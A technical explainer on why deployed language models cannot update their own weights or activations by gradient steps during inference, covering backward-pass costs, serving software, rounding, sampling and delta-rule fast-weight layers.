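# Gradient-based self-modification of a language model's internal state: why deployed models cannot do it and what it would require

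## What it would mean for a language model to change itself by gradients

In gradient-based self-modification, a running language model would compute how to change its own internal numbers to reduce some measure of error, then apply that change to itself. A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train one by running it on vast amounts of text, measuring its errors and using calculus to adjust the billions of numbers inside it. They normally freeze those numbers before putting the model into service. The mathematics doesn't require this freeze, and some research systems continue part of the adjustment while the model reads, so it is true only in a fairly narrow sense that a deployed model cannot modify itself this way.

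### The numbers inside a running model

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold whatever the model has retained from its training text and define the computation that turns an input into an output. In a deployed model they normally stay fixed, and all users share the same set.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that this computation produces. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer in turn computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and these vectors are the activations, also called hidden states. Different input text produces different activations, even though the weights stay the same. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. At the top of the stack, an output layer converts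 the last vector into next-token probabilities. The whole run from input to output is called a forward pass.

Attention uses the earlier tokens each time it processes a new one. For each token, each attention block computes a key and a value, two vectors that work roughly like a label and the contents behind it. When a new token comes in, the block compares that token's query vector with the keys of the earlier tokens and blends the values whose keys match best. To avoid recomputing the keys and values for every new token, the software that runs the model keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) describes how one full forward pass over a long document of T tokens stores T rows of keys and T rows of values in every layer. Full attention must then scan all of them for each further token, so the computation per token grows with the length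 of the text, as Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) point out in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. The cache remains in memory after the forward pass that filled it, but normally lasts no longer than the conversation.

Some models also have fast weights, a subset of weights or a weight-like memory that changes while the model processes one sequence. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these from slow weights, which stay fixed during inference and determine how the model updates and uses the fast weights. "Internal state" covers everything inside the model that shapes its next output, including weights, activations, the key-value cache and any fast weights. Because a model's activations change with every word it processes, saying that it "changed its internal state" means little without specifying which of these changed.

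### Training, inference and the gradient

Training needs a loss, a single number that the update is meant to reduce. For language models, the usual loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the actual next token. The gradient of the loss lists, for each number in the state, the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes. A backward pass computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. The update then moves each weight a small step against its gradient: W ← W − η∇L(W), where W is the weights, ∇L(W) is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

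Training repeats this cycle of forward pass, loss, backward pass and update many times. Inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, ordinarily uses only the forward pass. The model first processes the text it has received, a phase called prefill. It then produces new tokens one at a time, each of which becomes part of the input for the next, in a phase called decode. Neither phase requires a loss, so ordinary serving software does not need to compute a gradient. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement the static "train then deploy" paradigm.

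### A worked example

A network with one activation and two weights is enough to show why it matters which number a gradient step changes. The network takes an input x, computes the activation h = w₁·x, which stands in for a hidden state, and outputs y = w₂·h. The loss is L = ½(y − t)², where t is the target output. With x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and t = 2, the forward pass gives h = 0.5 and y = 1. The output is 1 below the target, so the loss is 0.5.

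The backward pass begins at the loss L, which changes at the rate dL/dy = y − t = −1 as y rises. A change in h reaches the output multiplied by w₂ = 2, so dL/dh = −1 × 2 = −2. A change in w₁ reaches h multiplied by x = 1, so dL/dw₁ = −2 × 1 = −2. (The example does not update w₂, whose gradient is dL/dw₂ = −1 × h = −0.5.) The calculation reuses x, h and y from the forward pass, so those values must be either kept in memory or recomputed.

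A step of size 0.1 on h subtracts 0.1 times the gradient, so h rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the output becomes 1.4 and the loss falls to 0.18. The loss would have fallen to 0.1 if the slope had stayed constant, but the slope flattens as the loss falls. A gradient is reliable only near the point where the backward pass computed it. With a step of size 0.5, h would reach 1.5 and the output 3, which is as far above the target as the original output was below it.

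The next time the network runs on x = 1, it computes h from w₁ and x again and gets 0.5, so the step on h has no lasting effect. In a transformer, however, such a step can affect the rest of a conversation, because changing the hidden state at one token also changes the keys and values that higher layers compute from it, and the model reads these from the cache when it processes later tokens. The effect ends when the cache is discarded.

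If we apply the same step to w₁ instead, the weight becomes 0.7, h becomes 0.7 and the output is again 1.4. The two changes happen to give the same output here because we chose x = 1, and the gradient for w₁ contains a factor of x. But changing w₁ also affects other inputs. For x = 3, the output rises from 3.0 to 4.2, even though x = 3 was not used in the loss.

Whether the move from 3.0 to 4.2 is learning or damage depends on the correct output for x = 3, which the update did not use. If the task is to double the input, the correct output is 6, so the loss there falls from 4.5 to 1.62 and the network has generalised from a single example. If 3.0 was already correct, the loss at x = 3 rises from 0 to 0.72, which is more than the 0.32 reduction at x = 1. Ordinary training averages gradients over many examples, which tends to prevent changes that help one example but hurt the others. A model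 that updated its weights on only the current conversation would not have this protection.

The equations for a real model have the same shape. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025), which concerns the output layer of large models, sets out the gradient for hidden states and the gradient for weights side by side. The output layer has a weight vector W_v for every token v in the vocabulary. Write P_v for the probability that the model gave to v. The error e_v is P_v − 1 if v is the token that actually came next, and P_v if it is not. Then:

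- the gradient for the hidden state h at one position is the sum of e_v·W_v over the whole vocabulary (error times weight, like −1 × w₂ in the small network);
- the gradient for the weight vector W_v is the sum of e_v·h over every position in every text of the batch (error times activation, like −1 × h for w₂).

A hidden-state gradient thus belongs to one token in one text, whereas a weight gradient pools every token that passed through the shared weights.

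A network's behaviour can change without any gradient. Suppose the small network takes an extra input c, so that h = w₁·x + c, and c is set to 0.2. Then h is again 0.7 and the output is 1.4. This is a toy version of adding text to a language model's context, which is the text the model processes when it answers. While c stays in place, it also changes the output for other inputs (x = 3 now gives 3.4), and removing it restores the network's original behaviour exactly.

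| Change to the network | Output for x = 1 | Later output for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gradient step on the activation h | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Gradient step on the weight w₁ | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Extra input c = 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.4 with c present, 3.0 without |

Most of what users experience as a chatbot learning comes from extra input. Telling a model that it did a good job, for example, does not change its weights. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning, but as MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains, that knowledge disappears before the next conversation. Products with a "memory" feature keep information between conversations by storing notes. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI publication Transformer, describes how the chatbot Claude stores chat information in a separate database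 and consults it much like an attached file.

Text in the context and changes to the weights are poor substitutes for each other. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights a set of 100 facts in both ways. The model answered 80% of questions correctly in the usual chat format when the relevant fact was in the prompt. When the facts had instead been written into the weights by repeated gradient steps, it answered 30% correctly in that format, against 78% on rephrased questions that followed the bare question-and-answer layout of the training text. Much of what the model had learned from the gradient steps was the layout. Saka also ran into the x = 3 problem at full size. After 30 facts had been written into the weights of a smaller model, its strict score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 86.5% to 48.5%.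 Saka attributes 24 of those 38 points to answers that no longer followed the expected format and 14 to worse reasoning.

### The strict claim and its five conditions

Deployed models are said to lack the ability to compute a gradient with respect to their own activations or weights and apply it to themselves, during inference and by their own choice. Training a company's next release on last month's conversations would not count, because the weights change outside the model's own inference. A correction that a user pastes into the chat would not count either, because it changes the activations without using a gradient. "Choice" here means that the model's own computation, rather than a schedule written by engineers, determines whether an update happens and what it changes. The term does not imply will or awareness.

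For the strict claim to hold of some system, five conditions have to be in place at once.

1. Access to internal values. The step on h required the values of y and w₂. A chat model's output is text, while the activations and weights that produced the text sit in memory that the serving software controls.

2. An objective. In the example somebody supplied t = 2. When a model reads existing text, the next token serves as a free target, and Tandon and colleagues use exactly that loss. When it answers a new question there is usually no target to be had. *Seek in the Dark* (2025), a method that adjusts hidden states for one problem at a time, brings in a reward function to score the answers instead. If the score is bad, a flawlessly computed gradient points the wrong way.

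3. A way to compute the gradient. The standard way is a backward pass. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) calls this "prohibitively expensive" at test time and estimates the gradient from forward passes alone: the method perturbs the vectors that represent the prompt at random, and infers a direction from how the model's confidence responds.

4. A path to write the change. A gradient has no effect until something subtracts it from the stored number. Even the storage format can get in the way. Saka had to keep a higher-precision copy of the weights for models in a common 16-bit format, because updates of about one part in ten thousand otherwise vanished in rounding.

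5. The model's own choice of what to change. This covers the material to learn from, the loss, the layers to alter, the size of the step, and whether to update at all.

The condition of choice is the most open to dispute. If a gradient routine runs after every thousand tokens, on layers that an engineer picked, nothing the model computes affects whether or where the update happens, so it seems misleading to say that the model modified itself. One could argue that the routine is as much a part of the model as the forward pass, since both are software multiplying matrices in the same program. This objection has some merit because the gradient's value depends on the model, but that dependence doesn't let the model choose whether or where to update.

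Some released models come closer to changing themselves by gradients. The Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 families contain layers that update a small internal memory at every token by a delta rule, which corrects the memory using the difference between what it returns and what it should return. Saka describes this as the same operation that a gradient step performs on a linear layer. So ordinary forward passes in these models already include a narrow kind of gradient-like update to the memory, which acts as a set of fast weights. Learned gates set the strength of each correction, but the designers fixed what counts as an error and which memory is corrected, and the slow weights do not change.

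An agent with a copy of its own weights, a graphics processor and permission to run code would be harder to classify. It could write and launch a training script with an objective of its choosing, but the gradient step would change a file. The running model would keep its old weights until something loaded the new ones, so on the strict reading this narrowly fails to count as self-modification. Someone who cares mainly about what such agents could become may reasonably consider that distinction minor.

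### Three weaker cases

In the most common of the weaker cases, outside software takes the gradient step. Test-time training, which updates part of a model during inference, is an example. In Tandon and colleagues' system, a fixed procedure adjusts some of the MLP layers as the model reads. The software can also update temporary state. *GradMem* (2026) takes a few gradient steps on the vectors of special memory tokens, and *Latent Compaction with Test-Time Training* (2026) updates slots in the key-value cache of a frozen model. Such methods are common enough that *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, gives them their own category, in which the hidden states are optimised while the weights usually stay frozen. The software has access to the values, a loss, a gradient and a place to write, but the model makes no decision about the update.

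A model can also make part of the decision and leave the calculus to an outside optimiser, the program that turns gradients into updates. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a framework in which a model receives a passage and writes its own training text about it, such as a list of implications. In a separate experiment on visual puzzles, the model also picked settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning then changes the weights. The model influences the update indirectly, because it writes the training text without seeing the gradient that text will produce, much as somebody could choose x and t in the small network without seeing h or w₁. SEAL's designers decided that an update would take place and which kinds of decision the model could make about it.

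The remaining case is *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint in which Fan, He and colleagues gave a model tools to inspect its hidden states and overwrite its weights with code, but blocked every call that would compute a gradient. The best edit by their 27-billion-weight model raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 mathematics problems that were not used during the editing. In the small network, this is like running it with w₁ = 0.5 and w₁ = 0.7, comparing the answers and keeping the better value. This case comes nearer to the strict claim than the other two in how much the model chooses, since it selects the layer, the direction and the size of the change. It still falls short because it uses no gradient and because the edit applies to a separate set of weights, while the model that writes it keeps its own weights unchanged for the whole session.

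All three weaker cases therefore exist in research, but the strict case does not exist in ordinary deployed models. Ordinary serving runs only forward passes, as Fan and colleagues note, so it takes no gradient steps on weights or activations. The frozen weights that Transformer describes would not rule out the strict case by themselves, because a gradient step on activations leaves the weights unchanged. Adam Zweiger, one of the two lead researchers on SEAL, told MIT EECS that "fully deployed self-adapting models are still far off", and he was speaking of systems in which an outside optimiser would still compute the gradients.

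## Why a model in service cannot run a backward pass on itself

A backward pass takes more arithmetic and far more memory than a forward pass, and engineers build serving software on the assumption that it will never need to run one. Even on a machine with spare capacity, sampling the model's output would break the chain of derivatives, and changing the weights would affect other users who depend on them. Engineers can work around nearly all of these obstacles, but each workaround has drawbacks.

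### The arithmetic

Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N weights costs about 2N operations per token. At each layer the backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's input and one for its weights, like the −2 for h and the −0.5 for w₂ in the small network. In a real model each of these takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives, so each adds another 2N. The total is 6N. For a model with 70 billion weights, that means 420 billion operations per token instead of 140 billion. (The count leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which overtake the rest only in long texts, at around 64,000 tokens for a large model.)

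The compute an update needs depends on what it changes. A frozen layer needs no weight gradient, so it only has to pass the activation gradient down. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) counts the backward pass through a frozen output layer as exactly as much compute as the forward pass through it. A gradient for a hidden state near the bottom of the stack therefore takes about 4N operations, including the forward pass. A gradient for a hidden state near the top takes much less, because the backward pass can stop there.

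An update takes more compute relative to the forward pass when it uses very little text. Epoch AI puts the ratio of backward to forward operations in typical layers after the first at 2:1 for large batches and 3:1 for small ones. The ratio is higher for small batches because the subtraction W − η∇L must be done once for every weight, whether the gradient came from a million tokens or from one.

Memory is a bigger obstacle to running a backward pass than arithmetic. Tripling or quadrupling the arithmetic would reduce a provider's margins, but it would hardly make the operation impractical.

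### The memory

A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB of memory to serve when each weight takes 2 bytes (16 bits). EleutherAI, a research group, adds up to 20% for the overhead of forward passes, which brings the total to up to about 168 GB.

Training usually uses an optimiser called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each update. *SlideDP* (2026), which describes a fine-tuning system, lists the memory needed per weight: 2 bytes for the working weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise "master" copy and 8 for Adam's two averages. At 16 bytes a weight, 70 billion weights need 1.12 TB, not counting activations. An H200, a data-centre GPU (graphics processor), holds 141 GB, so full training would fill eight of them.

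Published counts of training memory per parameter differ by convention. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives 12 bytes, leaving out the master copy of the weights, while Hugging Face's *Model training anatomy* gives 18. Adam's share of the total matters more than this difference, because a single plain gradient step, W − η∇L, doesn't need Adam's running averages.

| What the memory holds | Bytes per weight | 70 billion weights |
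|---|---|---|
| Weights only, for serving in 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Weights and gradients, for one plain step | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam, compressed by FlashOptim | 7 | 490 GB |
| Adam without a master copy | 12 | 840 GB |
| Adam with a 32-bit master copy | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The compressed figure comes from *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which stores each of Adam's averages in 8 bits and shrinks the master copy. It gets down to 5 bytes per weight by applying each layer's update as soon as the gradient is computed, then discarding the gradient. When fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model, it reduced peak memory from 175 to 113 GiB. That is still about seven times the 16 GB needed to serve the model in 16-bit, and activations account for part of the difference.

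The gradient for a layer's weights is the error at its output times its input, so the backward pass needs the input of every layer it updates. It also needs the inputs or outputs of nonlinear functions from the forward pass, including the softmax that turns attention scores into proportions. It needs no stored activations for a matrix multiplication with frozen weights, because passing the error back through it requires only the matrix. A serving engine keeps the keys and values in its cache and overwrites nearly all other activations once the next layer has used them.

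A backward pass takes a lot of memory even for one conversation. The open model Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, according to Yuan and colleagues. By EleutherAI's formula, a model with these dimensions would have to store about 183 GB of activations to run a backward pass over 8,192 tokens, even if it recomputed the attention scores instead of storing them.

Recomputation can save much more memory. The forward pass saves only the vectors that enter each layer, or each block of several layers. The backward pass works down from the top block. It reruns each block forwards from its saved vectors, uses the restored activations to compute that block's gradients, and discards those activations before moving to the next block. By EleutherAI's formula, this reduces the 183 GB to about 11 GB. Recomputation adds at most one extra forward pass, which raises the arithmetic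 from 6N to 8N.

Yuan and colleagues combine this technique with storing the weights, gradients and Adam's averages in the host computer's ordinary memory. MegaTrain sends one layer at a time to the GPU, computes with it and moves the gradients back. They trained models of up to 120 billion weights this way on a single H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory. So the 1.12 TB does not have to be stored on GPUs, and a well-equipped single machine can take gradient steps on a model larger than the one in the table.

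MegaTrain's method may be too slow to use while somebody waits for an answer. It streams the weights in three times per step, once each for the forward pass, the recomputation and the gradients. At the roughly 26 GB per second that Yuan and colleagues give for this kind of connection, transferring 140 GB three times takes about 16 seconds. In training, the transfers overlap with arithmetic on large batches, but a short message from one user requires too little arithmetic to cover the transfer time.

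### Software that only runs forwards

Most models run on PyTorch, a software library that normally records each operation and the values needed to compute its derivative. A backward pass goes through this record in reverse. Serving code turns the recording off. According to PyTorch's documentation, the *inference_mode* setting reduces overhead by not keeping this record, but values created under it cannot be used in recorded computations later. The setting also disables forward-mode differentiation, which computes derivatives during the forward pass and so doesn't need the record. To get a gradient for text the model had just processed, a program would have to process the text again with recording on.

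vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, applies this setting to the function that samples tokens, as *vLLM V1 GPUModelRunner Deep Dive* shows from the source code. The final hidden states reach that function in a container that vLLM labels "ephemeral". The engine then copies the chosen tokens out of GPU memory, and their log-probabilities if someone has asked for them, and the hidden states normally stay behind.

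PyTorch's setting for turning off gradient recording affects only the thread that enters it, so another thread on the same machine could record and differentiate as usual. Supplying the missing backward code takes more work than changing this setting. Serving engines get much of their speed from fused kernels, which are GPU programs that carry out several operations without writing the intermediate values to main memory. PyTorch cannot automatically differentiate a hand-written kernel. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers imported vLLM's forward kernels into a trainer so that it would reproduce vLLM's results bit for bit. They had to write and register the backward passes for those kernels themselves, though they describe these passes as simple.

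According to vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), that arrangement still needed two aligned copies of the model, one for the trainer and one for the engine. Later work let them share a single model definition. This matters because if the copy that computes the gradient rounds numbers differently from the copy that produced the text, the gradient is that of a slightly different function. *Defeating the trainer-generator* reports reinforcement-learning runs that failed to converge when the trainer and engine used different precision and the learning rate was too small to overcome the mismatch.

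### Updates that vanish in rounding

Serving formats are coarse, so small weight updates can be lost to rounding. The common 16-bit format, BF16, keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one, so just above 0.5 its representable values lie about 0.004 apart. If w₁ = 0.5 from the small network receives updates of one part in ten thousand, the size that Saka ran into, each adds 0.00005. That is far less than half the gap, so the result rounds back to 0.5. A hundred such updates should bring the weight to 0.505, but in BF16 it would stay at 0.5. Many engines serve quantised weights, which occupy only 8 or even 4 bits. A 4-bit number has at most 16 possible values, and although engines scale them to suit each group of weights, the gaps are much wider than in BF16.

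Training systems avoid the problem by accumulating updates in a more precise format and rounding only the copy that the forward pass reads. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), conventional low-precision training keeps three copies of each weight, in 32 bits, 16 bits, and either 8 or 4 bits. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues use less memory by storing a 16-bit weight and an 8-bit correction that records where the true value lies between neighboring 16-bit values. Near 0.5, this reduces the effective spacing to about 0.000015, which is fine enough to register the update of 0.00005.

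Stochastic rounding doesn't need a higher-precision copy of the weights. It rounds up or down at random, with odds that depend on how far the true value is from each neighbouring representable value. The update of 0.00005 would then move w₁ to the next value about once in 78 attempts, which is correct on average but noisy. *M+Adam* (2026) lists a version of Adam that uses stochastic rounding and keeps the weights only in 16-bit form.

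The rounding could also reduce the data sent to an engine when its weights are updated. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), small Adam steps rarely change the served version of a weight, so the engine would need only the weights that did change. With enough unchanged weights, a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes would shrink to hundreds of megabytes.

One can also leave the quantised weights unchanged and train a small adapter beside them. *Estimating vRAM* describes this common practice, in which the frozen base model is held in 8 or 4 bits and the adapter is trained in 16 or 32. The gradient can pass through the frozen matrices because the backward pass multiplies by them without changing them.

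### Sampled tokens stop the gradient

A model writes an answer by sampling discrete tokens from continuous probabilities. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If a change in the weights moved the probability of A to 0.601, the sampler would almost certainly still pick A given the same random draw, and the rest of the answer would start from the same token. The score of the finished answer therefore has a slope of zero with respect to that change. At the rare point where the choice flips to B, the score jumps and has no slope. In both cases, an optimiser has no slope it can use to decide how to change the weights.

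This problem doesn't arise with text that already exists, because the next token is fixed and the loss depends on the weights only through the probability the model gave that token. Every step from weight to loss is then smooth. This is why most methods that update a model during inference learn from text it has read. *GradLev* (Liu and Liu, 2026), for instance, scores each prediction against the token that arrives, runs a backward pass and updates some of the weights before the next prediction.

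Applying the same loss to the model's own answer, as if the sampled tokens were a document, produces a gradient, but the updates average to zero, so the model doesn't learn unless something distinguishes good samples from bad. Suppose the model answers either A or B, and a single number θ sets the probability p of A through the standard logistic function. With p = 0.6, raising θ increases the log-probability of A at the rate 1 − p = 0.4 and lowers that of B at the rate p = 0.6. A model that always reinforces what it sampled will push θ up by 0.4 in 60% of cases and down by 0.6 in the other 40%, for an average change of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

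Policy-gradient methods, also called score-function methods, multiply each push by a reward. Wang (2026) writes the basic rule as θ ← θ + μ·E[R(a)·∇log π(a)], where a is a sampled response, R(a) its reward, π(a) the probability that the model gave it, μ the step size and E an average over samples. Suppose A has probability p = 0.6 and earns a reward of 1, while B earns 0. The weighted push is then 0.4 when the model samples A and 0 when it samples B, which averages to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The expected reward is p, and its slope is p(1 − p) = 0.24, so the average is correct even though no derivative passed through the sampler.

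Individual samples are noisy, and none of them gives 0.24. If the rewards are 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, A is better by the same margin and the average is still 0.24, but the individual pushes are now +4.4 and −6.0. Subtracting a typical reward first removes much of this noise, but requires enough samples to estimate what is typical. A thousand-token answer adds more noise, since a single reward has to cover all thousand choices. Training runs can sample many answers to the same question, whereas a deployed model normally gives its user one and often gets no reward for it.

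### One copy of the weights, many users

Providers share weights between users because reading them is slow. An H200 GPU reads its memory at 4.8 TB per second, so reading 140 GB of weights takes about 29 milliseconds, and the GPU must do this for every new token. One read can serve fifty users who are each waiting for their next token.

A gradient step taken for one of them would change the answers for the other forty-nine, just as the step on w₁ changed the output for x = 3. It would also conflict with what vLLM calls batch invariance, a property that engine developers have worked to guarantee. Under batch invariance, the result for one request should not depend on the other requests in its batch.

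After a weight update, the cached keys and values of earlier tokens no longer match what the new weights would compute. The engine can either reprocess every open conversation from the start or keep using the old entries with the new weights. Liu and Liu chose the latter and treated past entries as constants in the backward pass. Their 300-million-weight language model avoids the mismatch because it adapts only the last MLP, and no attention block follows it.

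Private copies of the model would take 140 GB per user, or 140 TB for a thousand users, and the server could no longer read one set of weights for many users at once. Adapters need much less memory. In LoRA, the common form, a weight matrix W stays frozen and the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices that belong to one user. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, with B 8,192 by 16 and A 16 by 8,192, then B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, against 67 million in W. Adapting four such matrices in each of 80 layers takes 84 million numbers per user, or 168 MB at 16-bit precision.

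An engine can serve many adapters at once because it can compute Wx and BAx separately and add them. It runs the large multiplication by W once for the whole batch, then adds a small correction for each user. In this example the corrections increase the arithmetic by only about 0.1%, though the engine needs special kernels to handle a batch in which each user's B and A differ. A thousand stored adapters would take 168 GB, more than the base model, so an engine has to keep only the active ones on the GPU. vLLM has commands to list, remove and pin adapters. Moving an adapter from host memory to the GPU would take about 6 milliseconds over the connection in MegaTrain's H200 machine.

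Training an adapter takes more memory and computation than serving it. Training with Adam takes 16 bytes per weight, so each user's 84 million weights need 1.3 GB, which is modest enough that adapters largely solve the storage problem of private learning. But the gradient still has to pass back through the frozen model to reach the adapters in the lower layers, so the arithmetic falls by only about a third, from 6N to about 4N. The backward pass also still needs activations for the user's whole text.

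Nothing here prevents a commercial service from taking per-user gradient steps, but the provider would have to decide that the improvement was worth roughly doubling the arithmetic on each token the model learned from. There is little evidence so far that it is, and Liu and Liu call their own gains modest.

### The model has no address for its own numbers

A language model affects the world only through the tokens it produces. Some of these tokens form tool calls, which other software carries out. A token can refer to the hidden state at layer 40 or to a row of a weight matrix only if somebody has written a tool that gives it that meaning. A model can explain the mathematics of backpropagation and write correct code for it, yet have no way to run that code.

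A closed model behind an API (an interface that exchanges text with customers) cannot run a backward pass on itself because it has no access to its weights or activations. The weights sit on the provider's servers, and the inference engine discards the activations as it runs. If the model has a sandbox for running code, the sandbox is usually a different machine, so a training script written there would have no weight files to load.

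An open model that can execute code and read its own weight files is in a much better position to compute its own gradients. It can load a second copy of itself, leave gradient recording on, run the text of its current conversation through the copy, and obtain gradients for both the weights and the activations. The copy reproduces the original's activations up to small numerical differences, so the model does not need to intercept its own running process to obtain them. It does need the memory listed in the table above, and the process takes some time.

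Changing the running model requires writing the result back into it, which is already possible for weights. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating text and updating the model, so trainers regularly load new weights into a live engine. vLLM (2026) introduced a standard interface for this, along with a way to pause generation. The interface is meant for training frameworks, but an agent with permission to call it could, in principle, load its own update into the engine running it.

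Activations are harder to reach because they exist for only a fraction of a second, inside one forward pass. A tool would have to register a change in advance, such as a vector to add at a given layer from a given token on, and the inference engine would need extra code to apply it. Neither is difficult to build. In their weight-editing experiment, Fan and colleagues gave the model a way to specify which weights to edit, but no way to compute gradients.

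### Engineering choices and limits of principle

A provider with unlimited memory and the freedom to rewrite its serving software could leave recording on, write the missing kernels, add up updates in 32 bits and give every user an adapter. These obstacles come from decisions that make sense for a product meant to answer quickly and cheaply, and a provider building a different product could decide otherwise. The lack of an address is also a choice, but it depends on what the developer is willing to let the model access.

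More compute would not fix the break in the gradient at sampled tokens. The score of one sampled answer has no useful derivative, so a model needs several samples and a source of reward to learn from its own answers. Shared weights also impose a small logical limit, because a weight that all users share cannot also hold what only one of them has taught the model. Adapters avoid this limit because each one serves a single user.

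Updating after every token also forces the model to process a long prompt one token at a time, because the weights for each token depend on the gradient from the previous one. GPUs are most efficient when they process many tokens at once. Feng and colleagues instead update once per chunk and got their best results with chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing learned within a chunk can help until the next one begins. Sequential processing matters less in decode, because the model has to produce its tokens one at a time anyway.

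A standard backward pass takes at least about as much computation as the forward pass over the same layers, and better engineering can hide this extra computation but not remove it. Methods that estimate the gradient from forward passes alone are less accurate or need extra forward passes. A gradient-like step built into the forward pass, as in the delta-rule layers of the Qwen models, needs no gradient recording.

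## Whether a gradient step can happen inside the forward pass

For a single linear layer with a squared-error loss, the gradient is the product of two vectors, and the forward pass can compute both. A designer can therefore build the whole learning step into the layer as ordinary arithmetic, and some open models already work this way. These are real gradient steps, but they reduce only the layer's own error, because a layer in the middle of a network has no access to the model's final error. A network could in principle compute a fuller gradient by training another network inside its own activations, but the inner network would have to be much smaller.

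### The delta rule as one gradient step

The memory in such a layer is a matrix S. Multiplying S by a key vector k gives Sk, which is what the memory returns for that key. Suppose it should return the value v. A natural loss is half the squared distance between the two, L = ½‖Sk − v‖². The entry of S in row i and column j affects only the i-th output, and does so at the rate kⱼ, so its gradient is the i-th error times kⱼ. Written for the whole matrix, the gradient is (Sk − v)kᵀ, where kᵀ is k laid out as a row. A step of size β against it gives the delta rule:

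S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

Suppose a memory with one row starts at S = (0, 0) and receives the key k = (1, 0) with a target of 4. The memory returns 0, so the error is −4 and the gradient is (−4, 0). With β = 0.5, the step changes S to (2, 0), and the memory then returns 2 for that key. If the same key and target come up again, the error is −2, S becomes (3, 0) and the memory returns 3.

When the key has length 1, each repetition removes a fraction β of the remaining error, so β = 1 would write the value exactly in one step. Longer keys can make the rule unstable. With k = (3, 0) and β = 0.5, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.5, so the error grows. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) scales its keys to length 1 for this kind of reason.

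Each write also changes what the memory returns for similar keys. With S = (3, 0), the key (0, 1) still returns 0, because it is at right angles to the first key. But the key (0.6, 0.8) returns 1.8, although nothing has been stored under it. If the text pairs that key with 0 and β is 1, S becomes (1.92, −1.44), and the first key returns 1.92 instead of 3. Keys of d numbers can point in at most d directions at right angles to one another, so, as Yang and colleagues point out, collisions are inevitable once the text is longer than d tokens.

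### Linear attention as fast weights

Linear attention leaves out the softmax that ordinary attention applies to its scores. Its output for a query q is the sum of vᵢ(kᵢ·q) over all earlier tokens. Since q appears in every term, the layer can add up the products vᵢkᵢᵀ in one matrix S as the tokens arrive, then compute Sq to get the output. S has a fixed size and replaces ordinary attention's key-value cache, which grows with the text. Because S behaves like a weight matrix that the layer updates with each token, it is a set of fast weights.

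Adding vkᵀ is also a gradient step, but on the loss −(Sk)·v, which has no minimum. The loss keeps falling as the memory's output grows in the direction of v, so a repeated pair overshoots its target. The delta rule avoids this by subtracting the memory's current output for k from v before adding the update.

Yang and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet multiplies the old memory by a number α between 0 and 1 before making the correction. In ordinary training this would be weight decay. Setting α close to 0 clears the memory, which is useful when a text changes subject.

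| Update rule, writing 4 under the key (1, 0) | Output after one write | Output after two |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 4 | 8 |
| Delta rule, β = 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Gated delta rule, α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

For each token, the layer computes k, v, q, α and β from the hidden state, using slow weights learned in training. It then reads the memory, corrects it and reads it again. The delta-rule layers in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 are Gated DeltaNet layers and work this way.

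Yang and colleagues compared the two rules in models with 1.3 billion weights. When the models had to recall a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of essays, the gated version succeeded 92.2% of the time and the ungated version 18.6%. With repetitive filler instead of essays, there was little to clear from memory, and at 8,000 tokens the ungated version succeeded 98.8% of the time and the gated version 91.8%. Both versions are less accurate on realistic documents. Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6% on six retrieval tasks, compared with 37.0% for a transformer with full attention, which keeps every key and value. A hybrid that combined Gated DeltaNet, attention over a sliding window of recent tokens, and a third kind of layer averaged 40.1%.

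### A loss that belongs to one layer

The delta rule reduces an error that exists only inside its layer. The layer computes the target vector v from the current token, and v has no direct connection to the next token. In an 80-layer model, layer 20 corrects its memory before the 60 layers above it have run, so the correction cannot depend on whether the model's prediction is right. If a user points out a factual mistake, the layer stores associations from the user's message as it would from any other text, without computing how wrong the earlier answer was.

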